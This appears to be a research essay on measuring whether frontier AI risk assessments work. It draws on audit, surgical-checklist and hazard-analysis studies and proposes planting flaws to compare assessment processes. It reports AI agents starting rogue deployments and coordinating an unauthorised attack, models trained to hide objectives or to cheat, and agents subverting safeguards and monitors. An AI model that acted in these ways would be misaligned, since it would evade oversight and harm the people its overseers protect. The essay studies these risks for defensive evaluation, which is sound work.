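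The California result suggests that an inspector with legal authority can reduce common accidents by visiting a site and looking for hazards. A similar visit to an AI developer could check that filters are running, that former employees have lost their access and that someone reads the monitoring alerts. It would be much less useful for checking whether a model has dangerous goals. California's inspectors had detailed rules to enforce and could recognise most hazards on sight, but nobody has a reliable test for a model's goals.

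The study also does not measure the effect of knowing that an inspector might come, because the uninspected workplaces knew this too. A system of random inspections may therefore reduce injuries by more than 9.4%. The study does not compare inspections with other uses of the inspectors' time.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement in a two-year experiment on 473 factories.

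The existing system worked badly. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, which suggests that some auditors were not taking all the measurements. When independent engineers measured the same pollutants at the same plants, they found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

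The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

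Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more pollution at plants under the new one. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives, not from hiring more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system than in the control group. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the control group increased the difference. It shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

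Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up much, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. An honest audit therefore gave very dirty plants a stronger reason to cut pollution than it gave plants slightly over the limit.

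AI is similar in one respect, because frontier developers also choose their outside reviewers. Nobody has shown that these reviewers falsify anything, and METR has published serious criticisms of Anthropic's evidence. But a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has some of the same reasons to be lenient. A regulator or an industry fund could assign reviewers to developers, pay them a fixed fee, and have a second team repeat a randomly chosen fifth of their tests.

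Repeating a test works for a claim such as "The filter blocks 98% of these requests", but less well for "The risk of sabotage is very low", because no instrument measures that risk the way a meter measures sulphur dioxide. Random assignment also requires enough qualified reviewers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, and probably far fewer organisations worldwide can examine a frontier developer's most sensitive evidence.

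Honest reporting in Gujarat also reduced pollution because plants had reason to fear the regulator. California's SB 53, by contrast, does not penalise a developer simply for reporting that its models are dangerous. More honest reviews under that law might give the public a more accurate picture of the risk without changing the risk itself.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the treated plants got them all together. Some evidence suggests that paying for accuracy had its own effect. Reported pollution rose sharply at those plants when the bonus began, while their actual emissions seemed to be falling. The researchers roughly estimated that the changes cost an extra $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. This suggests that the new system was better than the old one, but the regulator might have achieved more by spending the same money on its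 own inspectors.

### Surgical checklists

In 2008, the World Health Organization wrote a 19-item checklist for operating teams. Before the first cut, for example, the team confirms the patient's identity, the operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to a rural district of Tanzania, in which deaths fell by almost half. Thousands of hospitals then adopted it. Ontario's health ministry made hospitals publish how often they used the checklist, and *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) reports the results.

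| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or procedures before the checklist | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or procedures after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after (not significant) |
| How hospitals introduced it | A local leader, training, and feedback on each hospital's weaknesses | Public reporting of use; no required team training, though most hospitals ran some kind of programme |

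The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario, since the confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. If the small drop in deaths was real, about 60 fewer people died in the three months after the hospitals adopted the checklist. But the study was large enough to show that a benefit as big as the one in the eight hospitals was very unlikely.

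The earlier study may have exaggerated the checklist's benefit. It compared each hospital with its own past, and staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching. Selective publication can also exaggerate benefits. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three. If only those six had published their results, the checklist would have looked very effective.

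Ontario's staff may also have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations, but Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such figures in an editorial described in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory but staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose teams had completed the whole list. That comparison is unreliable, because a team trying to save a dying patient is less likely to complete the checklist.

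Later research leaves the question fairly open. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues ran a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals, described in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which groups switch to the new process one after another in random order, so that early groups can be compared with those still waiting. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% according to Haugen (2020), or to 12.4% according to another paper by the team. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found inconsistent improvement in adverse events after surgery.

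After one of the original eight hospitals introduced the checklist, its complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, the largest drop in the study. The share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Yet no patient received all six of the safety steps that researchers tracked, either before or after the change. Much of the gain probably came from giving antibiotics on time, which doctors already knew to be effective but staff had often failed to do.

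AI developers also miss simple steps, such as confirming that the filters run on every route to a model, and a release checklist could help with those. For newer dangers, such as a model that behaves well only during tests, there may be no proven step to put on the list.

Ontario reached 98% reported compliance with little change in deaths. Similarly, every frontier developer could publish a safety framework and follow it on paper with little effect on harm, so a regulator couldn't tell whether the frameworks work by counting documents. To learn more, the regulator would have to observe some of the work, as the Norwegian and original studies did in part, or measure outcomes.

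### Experiments on hazard analysis

Engineers have also compared methods for finding hazards before anyone gets hurt. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested three of them on 21 students in Stuttgart:

- **Fault tree analysis** starts with an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it.
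- **Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA)** starts with each component and asks how it could fail and what would follow.
- **Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA)**, which Nancy Leveson developed, treats the system as a set of control loops and looks for unsafe commands, including ones that occur when nothing has broken.

Software might open a train's doors between stations because its designers never programmed it to check whether the train was moving. No part has failed, so an engineer who looks only for broken parts could miss the danger.

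The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The researchers then counted the safety requirements the students produced with each method, such as a rule that the doors must stay shut while the train moves.

| Method | Share of all the requirements found | Share of the types of requirement found | Average time |
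|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA found the most requirements but took the longest, so a fair comparison has to account for time. Dividing the average share of requirements found by the average time taken gives about 23% per hour for STPA, 21% for FMEA and 16% for fault trees. STPA is then only slightly ahead of FMEA, although its extra 22 minutes are well spent if they reveal a fatal hazard.

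The students rated the three methods as about equally easy to understand and use, even though they found almost twice as many requirements with STPA as with fault trees. A company that chose a method by asking its staff which was easiest would have little reason to prefer the one that yielded the most requirements.

Each average comes from only three group sessions, and the students had little experience of safety analysis. The percentages are also misleading, because "all the requirements" includes only those that at least one group found. A hazard that every group missed therefore doesn't lower any method's score. Planting known flaws in the material would solve this, because the researchers would know the full list in advance. They could also give fatal flaws more weight than trivial ones.

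Abdulkhaleq and Wagner summarise earlier experiments, with between 7 and 27 participants, that compared different kinds of fault tree. In a case study of an aircraft's wheel brakes, Leveson and colleagues reported that STPA identified hazards that the standard aerospace process left out. Leveson invented STPA, so a test by someone with no stake in it would be more convincing. None of these studies tested a safety case or measured accidents. They provide evidence about how well analysts find problems, but a developer would still have to act on the findings.

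### Two assessments of frontier AI in early 2026

The closest available comparison at frontier developers is between Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, and how hard it would be for the company to shut one down.

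| | Anthropic's report | METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Four kinds of catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models | One kind of risk, at four companies |
| Access | Anthropic's own models, staff and records | Each company's most capable internal models, their raw reasoning and a range of private information |
| Main conclusion | The risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust |
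| Expected change | Models will get better at subverting safeguards, so assessments and safeguards need to improve | Rogue deployments could become substantially more robust within months |
| Recommendations | Company plans, set beside Anthropic's proposals for the whole industry | Regular outside assessment of every developer's internal AI use, with clearer rules on disclosure |
| Control over publication | Anthropic | METR, though companies could redact private information |

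The two conclusions are compatible, although METR's sounds more alarming. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe, and it treats a lasting rogue deployment as one of eight routes by which sabotage could lead to one. If agents had a 10% chance of starting a small rogue deployment in a given year, and one in 10,000 such deployments ended in catastrophe, the yearly risk of catastrophe by this route would be one in 100,000. METR could then fairly call a rogue deployment plausible, and Anthropic could fairly call the risk of catastrophe very low.

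The reports may also describe different models. Anthropic's report focused on Claude Opus 4.6, but METR may have examined a more capable model. METR's assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of the much stronger Mythos Preview on 24 February. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so its overall conclusion does not show whether Anthropic's agents were more or less worrying than other companies' agents.

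The two organisations also did not work independently. METR drew on system cards and information from the companies, and it included results from a separate exercise in which one of its staff tested Anthropic's defences from inside the company. If Anthropic had misunderstood its own monitoring, METR could have repeated the error, and agreement between the reports would then be weaker evidence than it seemed.

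METR discloses other limits. Before approving the use of its private information, any company could have left the project without the public finding out. METR allowed some redactions without mentioning them, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor very relevant. It says it depends on good relationships with the companies. These pressures would tend to make METR's report milder, and Anthropic's interest in continuing to release models would do the same to Anthropic's report, so even the more worrying of the two could be too optimistic.

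It could also be too pessimistic, because nobody knows what the true level of risk was in March 2026. The later Hugging Face attack does not show which report was more accurate. The agents that took part coordinated without permission, which fits METR's concern, but they were OpenAI's, and Anthropic's report covered only Anthropic's models.

The attack is better evidence of whether METR's process reduced harm. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June lists the Frontier Risk Report as published, and METR had prepared a private report for each company before the public one. OpenAI therefore had an outside warning about rogue agents before July, but the attack still happened. METR's work may have led OpenAI to prevent other incidents or limit this one, but only a record of OpenAI's earlier plans could show that.

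## A study that could be run at frontier developers

No frontier developer has published a test of its usual risk assessment against an alternative that costs the same. Researchers in other fields have run parts of such a test. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven European teams separately assessed the same ammonia storage plant. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* covers 22 randomised trials of peer review at biomedical journals, two of which used invented papers with errors added. The design proposed below combines methods like these, and nobody has carried it out.

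### The steps

1. The developer registers its release plan and safeguards with an outside coordinator, including the findings that would change the plan.
2. A small group plants flaws in copies of the evidence and test systems, and gives the coordinator a sealed list of them.
3. Two teams assess the same model in the same weeks, with equal budgets and equal access. One follows the developer's usual process and the other follows the alternative.
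4. Both teams hand in their findings. The coordinator then reveals the planted flaws, the teams correct their files, and an editor puts both files into the same format.
5. Two panels, drawn by lot from one pool of qualified people, each read one file. They decide whether to release the model, release it with changes or wait. Neither panel knows which process produced its file.
6. The developer carries out the stricter decision.
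7. After six months, independent judges score both decisions, again without knowing which process lay behind each.

The registered plan serves as the opening entry in a decision record. A third panel should read only this plan and no assessment. The panel's decision would not be binding, but it would show what informed people would have done without either process.

The study's budget could be based on a recent outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case. The company had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. A study could give each of two teams the same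 amount of time for a major release. One team would write the usual assessment. The other might attack the safeguards and check that they run on every route to the model, then write a short summary.

Differences between teams could easily hide a difference between processes. The seven teams at the ammonia plant worked from the same documents and the same answers to their questions, and all of them identified the most important hazards. But their estimates of how often one pipe would rupture ranged from once in 2,500 years to once in 50 million years. Lauridsen and colleagues traced such gaps partly to teams assuming different lengths of pipe and using different failure data. The coordinator should therefore randomly assign people to the two processes for each model. For a few models, both teams should follow the usual process, to show how often teams disagree when the process is the same.

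Giving both teams equal access is just as important. In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained a model to have an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that three succeeded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that the team that failed was the one without access to the training data. If only one of the two teams in a study could see the training data, a difference in their results might be due more to access than to the process.

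Hiding the process from the panels will be difficult because a risk report looks very different from a hacker's notes. The common format helps, but it also removes any persuasive advantage that watching someone break a filter may have over reading about it. The coordinator should also ask the panels to guess which process produced what they read, and treat the blinding as failed if they are right much more than half the time.

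### Planted flaws

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose planting flaws in the work of AI agents and in the proposals that people at frontier developers approve. They point out that American airports already project images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the examiner knows. Apollo Research, where they work, has planted failures in records of AI agents to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors miss. They found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Apollo has some interest in promoting tests it already runs, but the airport and laboratory precedents can be checked independently of Apollo.

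Suppose the group plants 40 flaws. The team using the usual process finds 22 (55%), and the team using the alternative finds 30 (75%). With only 40 flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the usual process's detection rate runs from about 40% to 69%.

Both teams faced the same 40 flaws, so the coordinator can also compare their results flaw by flaw. Suppose both teams found 18 of the flaws, only the team using the alternative process found another 12, only the team using the usual process found another 4, and both missed the remaining 6. If the two processes were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time, so this result would be promising for the alternative but not conclusive.

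The detection rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real flaws a team missed. If the team's usual process catches 55% of planted flaws and found 11 real ones, the model had about 20 real flaws and the team missed about 9. The main weakness of this method is that it assumes planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. People can only plant flaws they have thought of, so the planted flaws will not include the hardest real ones.

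The group could make the planted failures realistic by basing them on past ones. For example, it could switch off a filter on one route in a copy of the system, or leave one employee's answer out of a survey. It should also plant errors of reasoning. DeepMind's safety case assumed that an AI would need the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues objected that in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. The group could put a similar assumption in a planted file, and the assessors would have to think of the counterexample.

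The group could also plant a flawed model. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers deliberately trained to cheat. It took part in every simulated version of the recent unauthorised cyberattacks, but was very hard to identify as misaligned from normal behavioural tests. If neither process could tell Hacker-Opus from an ordinary model, that would be worth knowing, even though it wouldn't show which process was better.

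Developers should expect low scores at first. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomised 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a medical journal, and sent them papers with planted errors, including nine major ones in each. The reviewers found fewer than three of the major errors on average before any training, and short training courses barely helped.

To discourage false alarms, the coordinator could let each team submit at most 60 findings, ranked by importance. The coordinator should also report the share of serious flaws caught separately, because a process that catches 35 trivial flaws and misses the 5 serious ones would score 88% overall.

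### Estimating what both teams missed

Because the two teams work separately, the coordinator can use the ecologists' fish-counting method to estimate how many real flaws both missed:

estimated total = flaws found by team A × flaws found by team B ÷ flaws found by both

If team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, then team B has found half of the flaws team A found. Assuming it also found half of all flaws, its 15 are half of the total, so the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together the teams found 25 different flaws, so about 5 remain. With numbers this small the estimate is loose, and anywhere from none to about 11 remaining flaws would be plausible.

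The estimate also depends on a referee judging whether two differently worded findings describe the same flaw. If a stricter referee counted 8 matches instead of 10, the estimated total would rise to 37.5 flaws, and the number not yet found would double to about 10.

Flaws are almost never equally easy to find, and this can badly distort the estimate. Suppose a model has 30 flaws. Both teams find the ten obvious ones, and each team has a 25% chance of finding each of the other 20. Each team finds about 15, with about 11 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 20. The teams would think they had missed about one flaw when they had missed about 11.

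Software engineers began using capture-recapture in 1992 to estimate the faults left after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam say in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the method underestimates the remaining faults because software does not fully meet its assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

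A study could get around the shortage of inspectors by having four people on each team write separate lists before they talk to one another. Barrett and colleagues recommend this for a different reason, to avoid groupthink.

The formula can instead overestimate the total if the processes specialise. For example, a team that reads documents and a team that attacks filters may share few findings because they look in different places.

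Even when the estimate of how many failures were missed is roughly right, it doesn't show how common those failures are. In a hospital study, two teams each listed 50 ways that treatment with two antibiotics could go wrong. The lists had 17 in common, which implies a total of about 147 possible failures, including about 64 that neither team found. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then compared the lists with 22 incidents that staff had reported. Nine were of kinds that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

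If both teams use the same AI model to search transcripts, both will miss whatever that model misses. Their lists will then overlap more than they should, and the formula will underestimate the total number of flaws. The teams should use models from different developers where security allows it. The coordinator can also check the formula against the planted flaws, whose number is known. In the example above, the teams found 22 and 30 planted flaws with 18 in common, so the formula gives about 37 when the true number is 40. If it gave 25, its estimate for the real flaws shouldn't be trusted.

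Anthropic's July search for cyber incidents relied on AI agents to find the relevant test runs, and the agents missed the set that contained the January incident. Anthropic discovered that set only while assembling transcripts for METR. Planting a few marked transcripts across all the test environments could have exposed the gap a month earlier.

### Comparing paired decisions

Finding flaws is useful only if it leads to better decisions. For each model, the judges compare the two panels' decisions and say which was better, or call it a tie. Suppose four developers each contribute ten pairs of decisions in a year, and 22 of the 40 pairs are ties. Of the other 18, the alternative does better in 14 and worse in 4.

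An exact sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if neither process were better and each of the 18 results were a coin toss. The chance of 14 or more heads in 18 tosses is about 1.5%. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to a two-sided p-value of about 0.03, so luck is a fairly poor explanation for the 14 to 4 split. The 22 ties mean that the choice of process made no visible difference to most decisions.

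The test assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 18 pairs came from only three models, and all six decisions about each model went the same way, the study would effectively have only three independent results. Even if all three were in the same direction, the two-sided p-value would be 0.25.

The test also ignores how much better each decision was. If an alternative process won 14 comparisons by choosing a slightly better filter and lost 4 by releasing a dangerous model, the p-value would still be 0.03. The judges should record the size of each difference, and the study should report the worst decision under each process.

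To test the panels on decisions with a known right answer, the coordinator could give them practice cases in which a serious planted flaw makes release a mistake, and count how many of these releases they refuse. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a similar measure because they worry that people will approve whatever an AI agent recommends. They cite a recent trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. Practice cases have to stay separate from real releases, or a missed flaw could end up in a product.

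Executives may refuse to let a panel decide a major release. If so, the panels could record their decisions privately before the executives make theirs, and the judges could score both sets of decisions. The study would still compare the two processes, though the panels might take less care over decisions that have no consequences.

### Staggered introduction

Two full teams may be impractical, since few people have both the skill and the clearance to examine a frontier model. A developer could instead switch its product lines to the alternative in random order, one at a time, as the Norwegian hospitals did with the surgical checklist.

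| Product line | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Usual | Alternative | Alternative | Alternative | Alternative |
| Business platform | Usual | Usual | Alternative | Alternative | Alternative |
| Internal research agents | Usual | Usual | Usual | Alternative | Alternative |
| Consumer chatbot | Usual | Usual | Usual | Usual | Alternative |

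*The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) recommends this arrangement when an organisation can't introduce a change everywhere at once. It also works with whole companies instead of product lines. Assessors keep doing their ordinary jobs, which answers Habli and colleagues' concern that tight experimental control can make a result less believable.

The fairest comparison is between product lines in the same quarter. Suppose the detection rate for planted flaws is falling on every line because AI agents produce more work than people can check. Over the year, it falls from 60% to 40% on lines still waiting to switch to the alternative, and from 60% to 50% on lines that have switched. A before-and-after comparison would make the alternative look harmful, but in the last quarter the detection rate is 10 percentage points higher on the lines using it.

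The design has its own weaknesses. Staff who learn a trick on the coding agent may use it on the chatbot before the chatbot's turn, which shrinks the difference. Ideally, teams would not know when they are due to switch, but they may want time to prepare, as *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* acknowledges.

The small number of product lines is a bigger problem. *The efficacy of Protected Mealtimes in hospitalised patients* reports a staggered trial with three hospital wards, one of which switched each week. Three wards can switch in only six different orders, so a test based only on the random order can't give a p-value below one in six. Four product lines can switch in 24 orders, and six can switch in 720. A developer with four lines could get a usable answer only if the pattern were almost perfect, so it would be better for several developers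 to pool their results.

### What each outcome would justify claiming

The outcomes run from the easiest to measure to the ones that matter most.

| Outcome | Possible measure | What a clear difference would justify claiming |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | Share of planted flaws that each team finds | The process is better at finding flaws of these kinds |
| Decisions changed | Panels depart from the registered plan, and judges prefer the result | The process leads to better decisions |
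| Safeguards shown to work | Share of identical attacks that get past each set of safeguards | The process leads to stronger protection against these attacks |
| Incidents | Escapes, thefts and confirmed misuse in real use | The process prevents real failures |
| Harm | Deaths, injuries and losses | The process makes people safer |

Safeguard tests are probably the best compromise. A developer can carry out only one of the two panels' decisions on a real product, so nobody will see what the other decision would have led to. But engineers can build both sets of safeguards in a test environment and run the same 1,000 attacks against each. If 40 attacks get past the safeguards that came from the usual process and 15 get past the others, the alternative process produced stronger protection. The result would not cover attacks that nobody thought to include.

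Incidents and harm are too rare to compare in a study of this size, and many other things affect them. The study should still record both, because one serious incident could reveal a kind of flaw that the group never planted, and several studies together might eventually have enough records to compare.

### Small numbers and fast-changing models

With 18 untied pairs, the study could miss a real advantage. If the alternative were truly better in 70% of such pairs, it would have only about a one in three chance of reaching a p-value below 0.05, which requires winning 14 of the 18. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 50 untied pairs, or about 110 decisions over nearly three years at the rate in the example.

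A one-year study could therefore detect only a large difference. This is a reason to put more weight on planted flaws, since a coordinator can add dozens of them, and to include smaller decisions, such as whether to exempt a customer from a filter. But performance on small decisions may not predict performance on the rare ones that matter most, such as how to respond when a model first shows signs of hiding its aims.

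The developers who agree to take part may also be unusually careful. *The present and future of peer review* raises the same concern about journals that volunteer for experiments. A result from four companies would be decent evidence about those companies but weaker evidence about one that refused to take part.

Models may change before the judges finish. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, which show the share of the company's AI research and development work led by its AI rising from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Assessors who could follow most of that work in February may have been unable to by August.

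Six months is a long time to wait for scores at this pace, but tests with planted flaws give results within weeks. The coordinator could publish detection rates every quarter and require both processes to stay fixed during each quarter. If the alternative process stayed ahead for four quarters and several generations of models, it would probably stay ahead for a little longer. If its lead disappeared with each new model, developers would learn that no single study could establish which process is better.

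### Secrecy

Developers will not want competitors or attackers to see a list of their safety flaws. The ammonia plant's owners had a similar worry, and the project changed details of the surroundings and weather so that readers could not identify the site. The teams' full reports stayed private, and the coordinators published a summary.

An AI study could do something similar. The counts, detection rates and scores reveal little about how to attack a model. Planted flaws are also easier to publish than real ones, because they never existed in the product.

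Readers of summaries have to rely on the coordinator's judgement, just as readers of METR's reviews have to rely on METR's. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and says that METR did not publish the prompts behind its own Hugging Face investigation. A reasonable compromise is to publish every planted flaw, the scoring rules and the anonymous scores once the study ends.

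The contract should also prevent a developer from narrowing the study when the results look bad. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was meant to verify how much computing power the company devotes to safety, but that this check dropped out of the scope partway through. They don't say why. In a study comparing processes, a similar change could remove the measure on which the usual process was doing worse.

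### Hindsight and performing for the study

Judges who know that a model later caused an incident tend to think that releasing it was foolish, even if nobody could have foreseen the problem. One group of judges should therefore score each decision straight away, using only what a competent assessor could have known. A second group should score it six months later, using everything learned since. If the alternative scores better only with the second group, it may just have been lucky. The practice cases avoid this problem because their right answers are fixed in advance.

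Assessors who expect planted flaws will look harder than usual. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how much people catch in normal work. Assessors may also learn to spot the planting itself, for instance by looking for recently edited files, which would raise their scores without making them better at finding real flaws.

The group can avoid some of this by spreading the planted flaws thinly over the year, varying how it hides them and telling staff only that tests will happen at some point. Managers should not tie bonuses to planted flaws, since that would reward people for hunting them at the expense of real ones. If teams catch more planted flaws but the number of real flaws they find stays level, they are probably learning to recognize the tests.

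Extra vigilance affects both teams, so it distorts the comparison between them less than it distorts either score. The vigilance could become useful if the tests never stopped, in the same way that airport screeners who always expect a fake gun on the screen have a reason to look for real ones.

### The ethics of withholding a process

Withholding an assessment for the sake of an experiment seems wrong if the assessment might prevent a catastrophe. The two-team design avoids this because every model gets both assessments and the developer follows the stricter decision. If either team finds a serious real flaw, it should tell the developer at once. The developer can then fix the product while the other team continues assessing an unchanged copy, so the two assessments can still be compared.

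Following the stricter decision will delay some safe releases, and users will lose the benefits those models would have provided in the meantime. The study should count those delays against the process that caused them.

Staggered introduction is harder to defend, because some product lines have to wait. According to *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, delaying a change mainly to measure its effect is ethical only when there is real doubt about whether the change helps. If an organisation is going to introduce the change in phases anyway, randomising the order does no additional harm. There is plenty of doubt about whether the alternatives to a written risk assessment would help. The waiting product lines would keep the usual process and all legally required checks, so they would be no worse protected than they are today.

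Dropping the usual process from a real release to see whether anything goes wrong would be much harder to justify. The panel that reads only the registered plan provides most of the same information without exposing anyone to that risk.

### Who could run it and pay for it

The ammonia project is a good model for how to organise this study, but it took three years, and this study should be faster. The European Union funded the project, two public research institutes coordinated it, and the seven teams came from a regulator, a university, a consultancy and several research centres. One of its aims was to explain the discrepancies between teams, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

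For AI, the coordinator needs enough authority to hold sealed plans and enough independence to publish unwelcome results. Pistillo and colleagues want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set standards for reporting how far companies have handed research decisions to AI, with independent or government assessors checking the reports. That centre, or a similar institute elsewhere, could coordinate this study. METR's team inside Anthropic has the access to plant realistic flaws, but it should not also judge the results, because it has already published opinions on Anthropic's usual process.

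The assessments themselves are affordable. Suppose 12 of the 40 decisions are major releases that take each team four person-months, and the other 28 are smaller ones that take each team two person-weeks. The two teams would need about 124 person-months in total, or about ten person-years. Assuming $500,000 per person-year, that costs about $5 million. Developers already pay for the usual assessments, which are half of this, so the extra cost is about $2.5 million, plus the panels, the judges and the people who plant the flaws.

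Developers could pay into a common fund that gives the coordinator a fixed sum in advance, much as a central fund paid the pollution auditors in Gujarat. A government or a charity could also pay. Access matters more than the money, and it depends on the developers' consent unless a law requires it.

### Results that would count against the usual process

The coordinator should publish the criteria for success before the first assessment begins. Otherwise, supporters of the usual process could explain away any bad result, and its critics could pick whichever measure made the process look worst.

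The most damaging result would be false assurance. Suppose that, in 20 practice cases with a serious planted flaw, panels that read only the release plan wrongly approve 8, and panels that read the usual assessment wrongly approve 15. The two panels disagree on nine cases, and in eight of those the panel with the assessment is the one that wrongly approves. An exact sign test on the nine cases gives a p-value of about 0.04. The usual assessment would then be making decisions worse, and a developer should stop relying on it for such decisions until it had found out why.

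It would also be a bad sign if the usual assessment never changed a decision. If the panels that read it made the same decision as the plan-only panels in all 40 real cases, the true rate of changed decisions would probably be below about 7%. The assessment could still be worth doing if one of those rare changes prevented a disaster, but its supporters could no longer claim that it regularly improves decisions. They would need other evidence, such as good results on the practice cases.

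If the alternative finds more serious planted flaws, wins the paired decisions by about 14 to 4 and leads to safeguards that stop more attacks, the developer should move most of its effort to the alternative. It might keep a shorter written report, since regulators require one and outsiders need something to read. If the alternative finds more planted flaws but does no better on the other two measures, the case for switching is weaker, and the developer should look at why the extra findings did not improve its decisions.

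A close result would be harder to interpret. If the alternative won 10 of 18 untied pairs, the result would be compatible with it being better in about 31% to 78% of such cases, so it would not show that the processes are equally good. The developer would have no reason to abandon its usual process, but it would also have no evidence for telling the public that this process works better than spending the same money another way.
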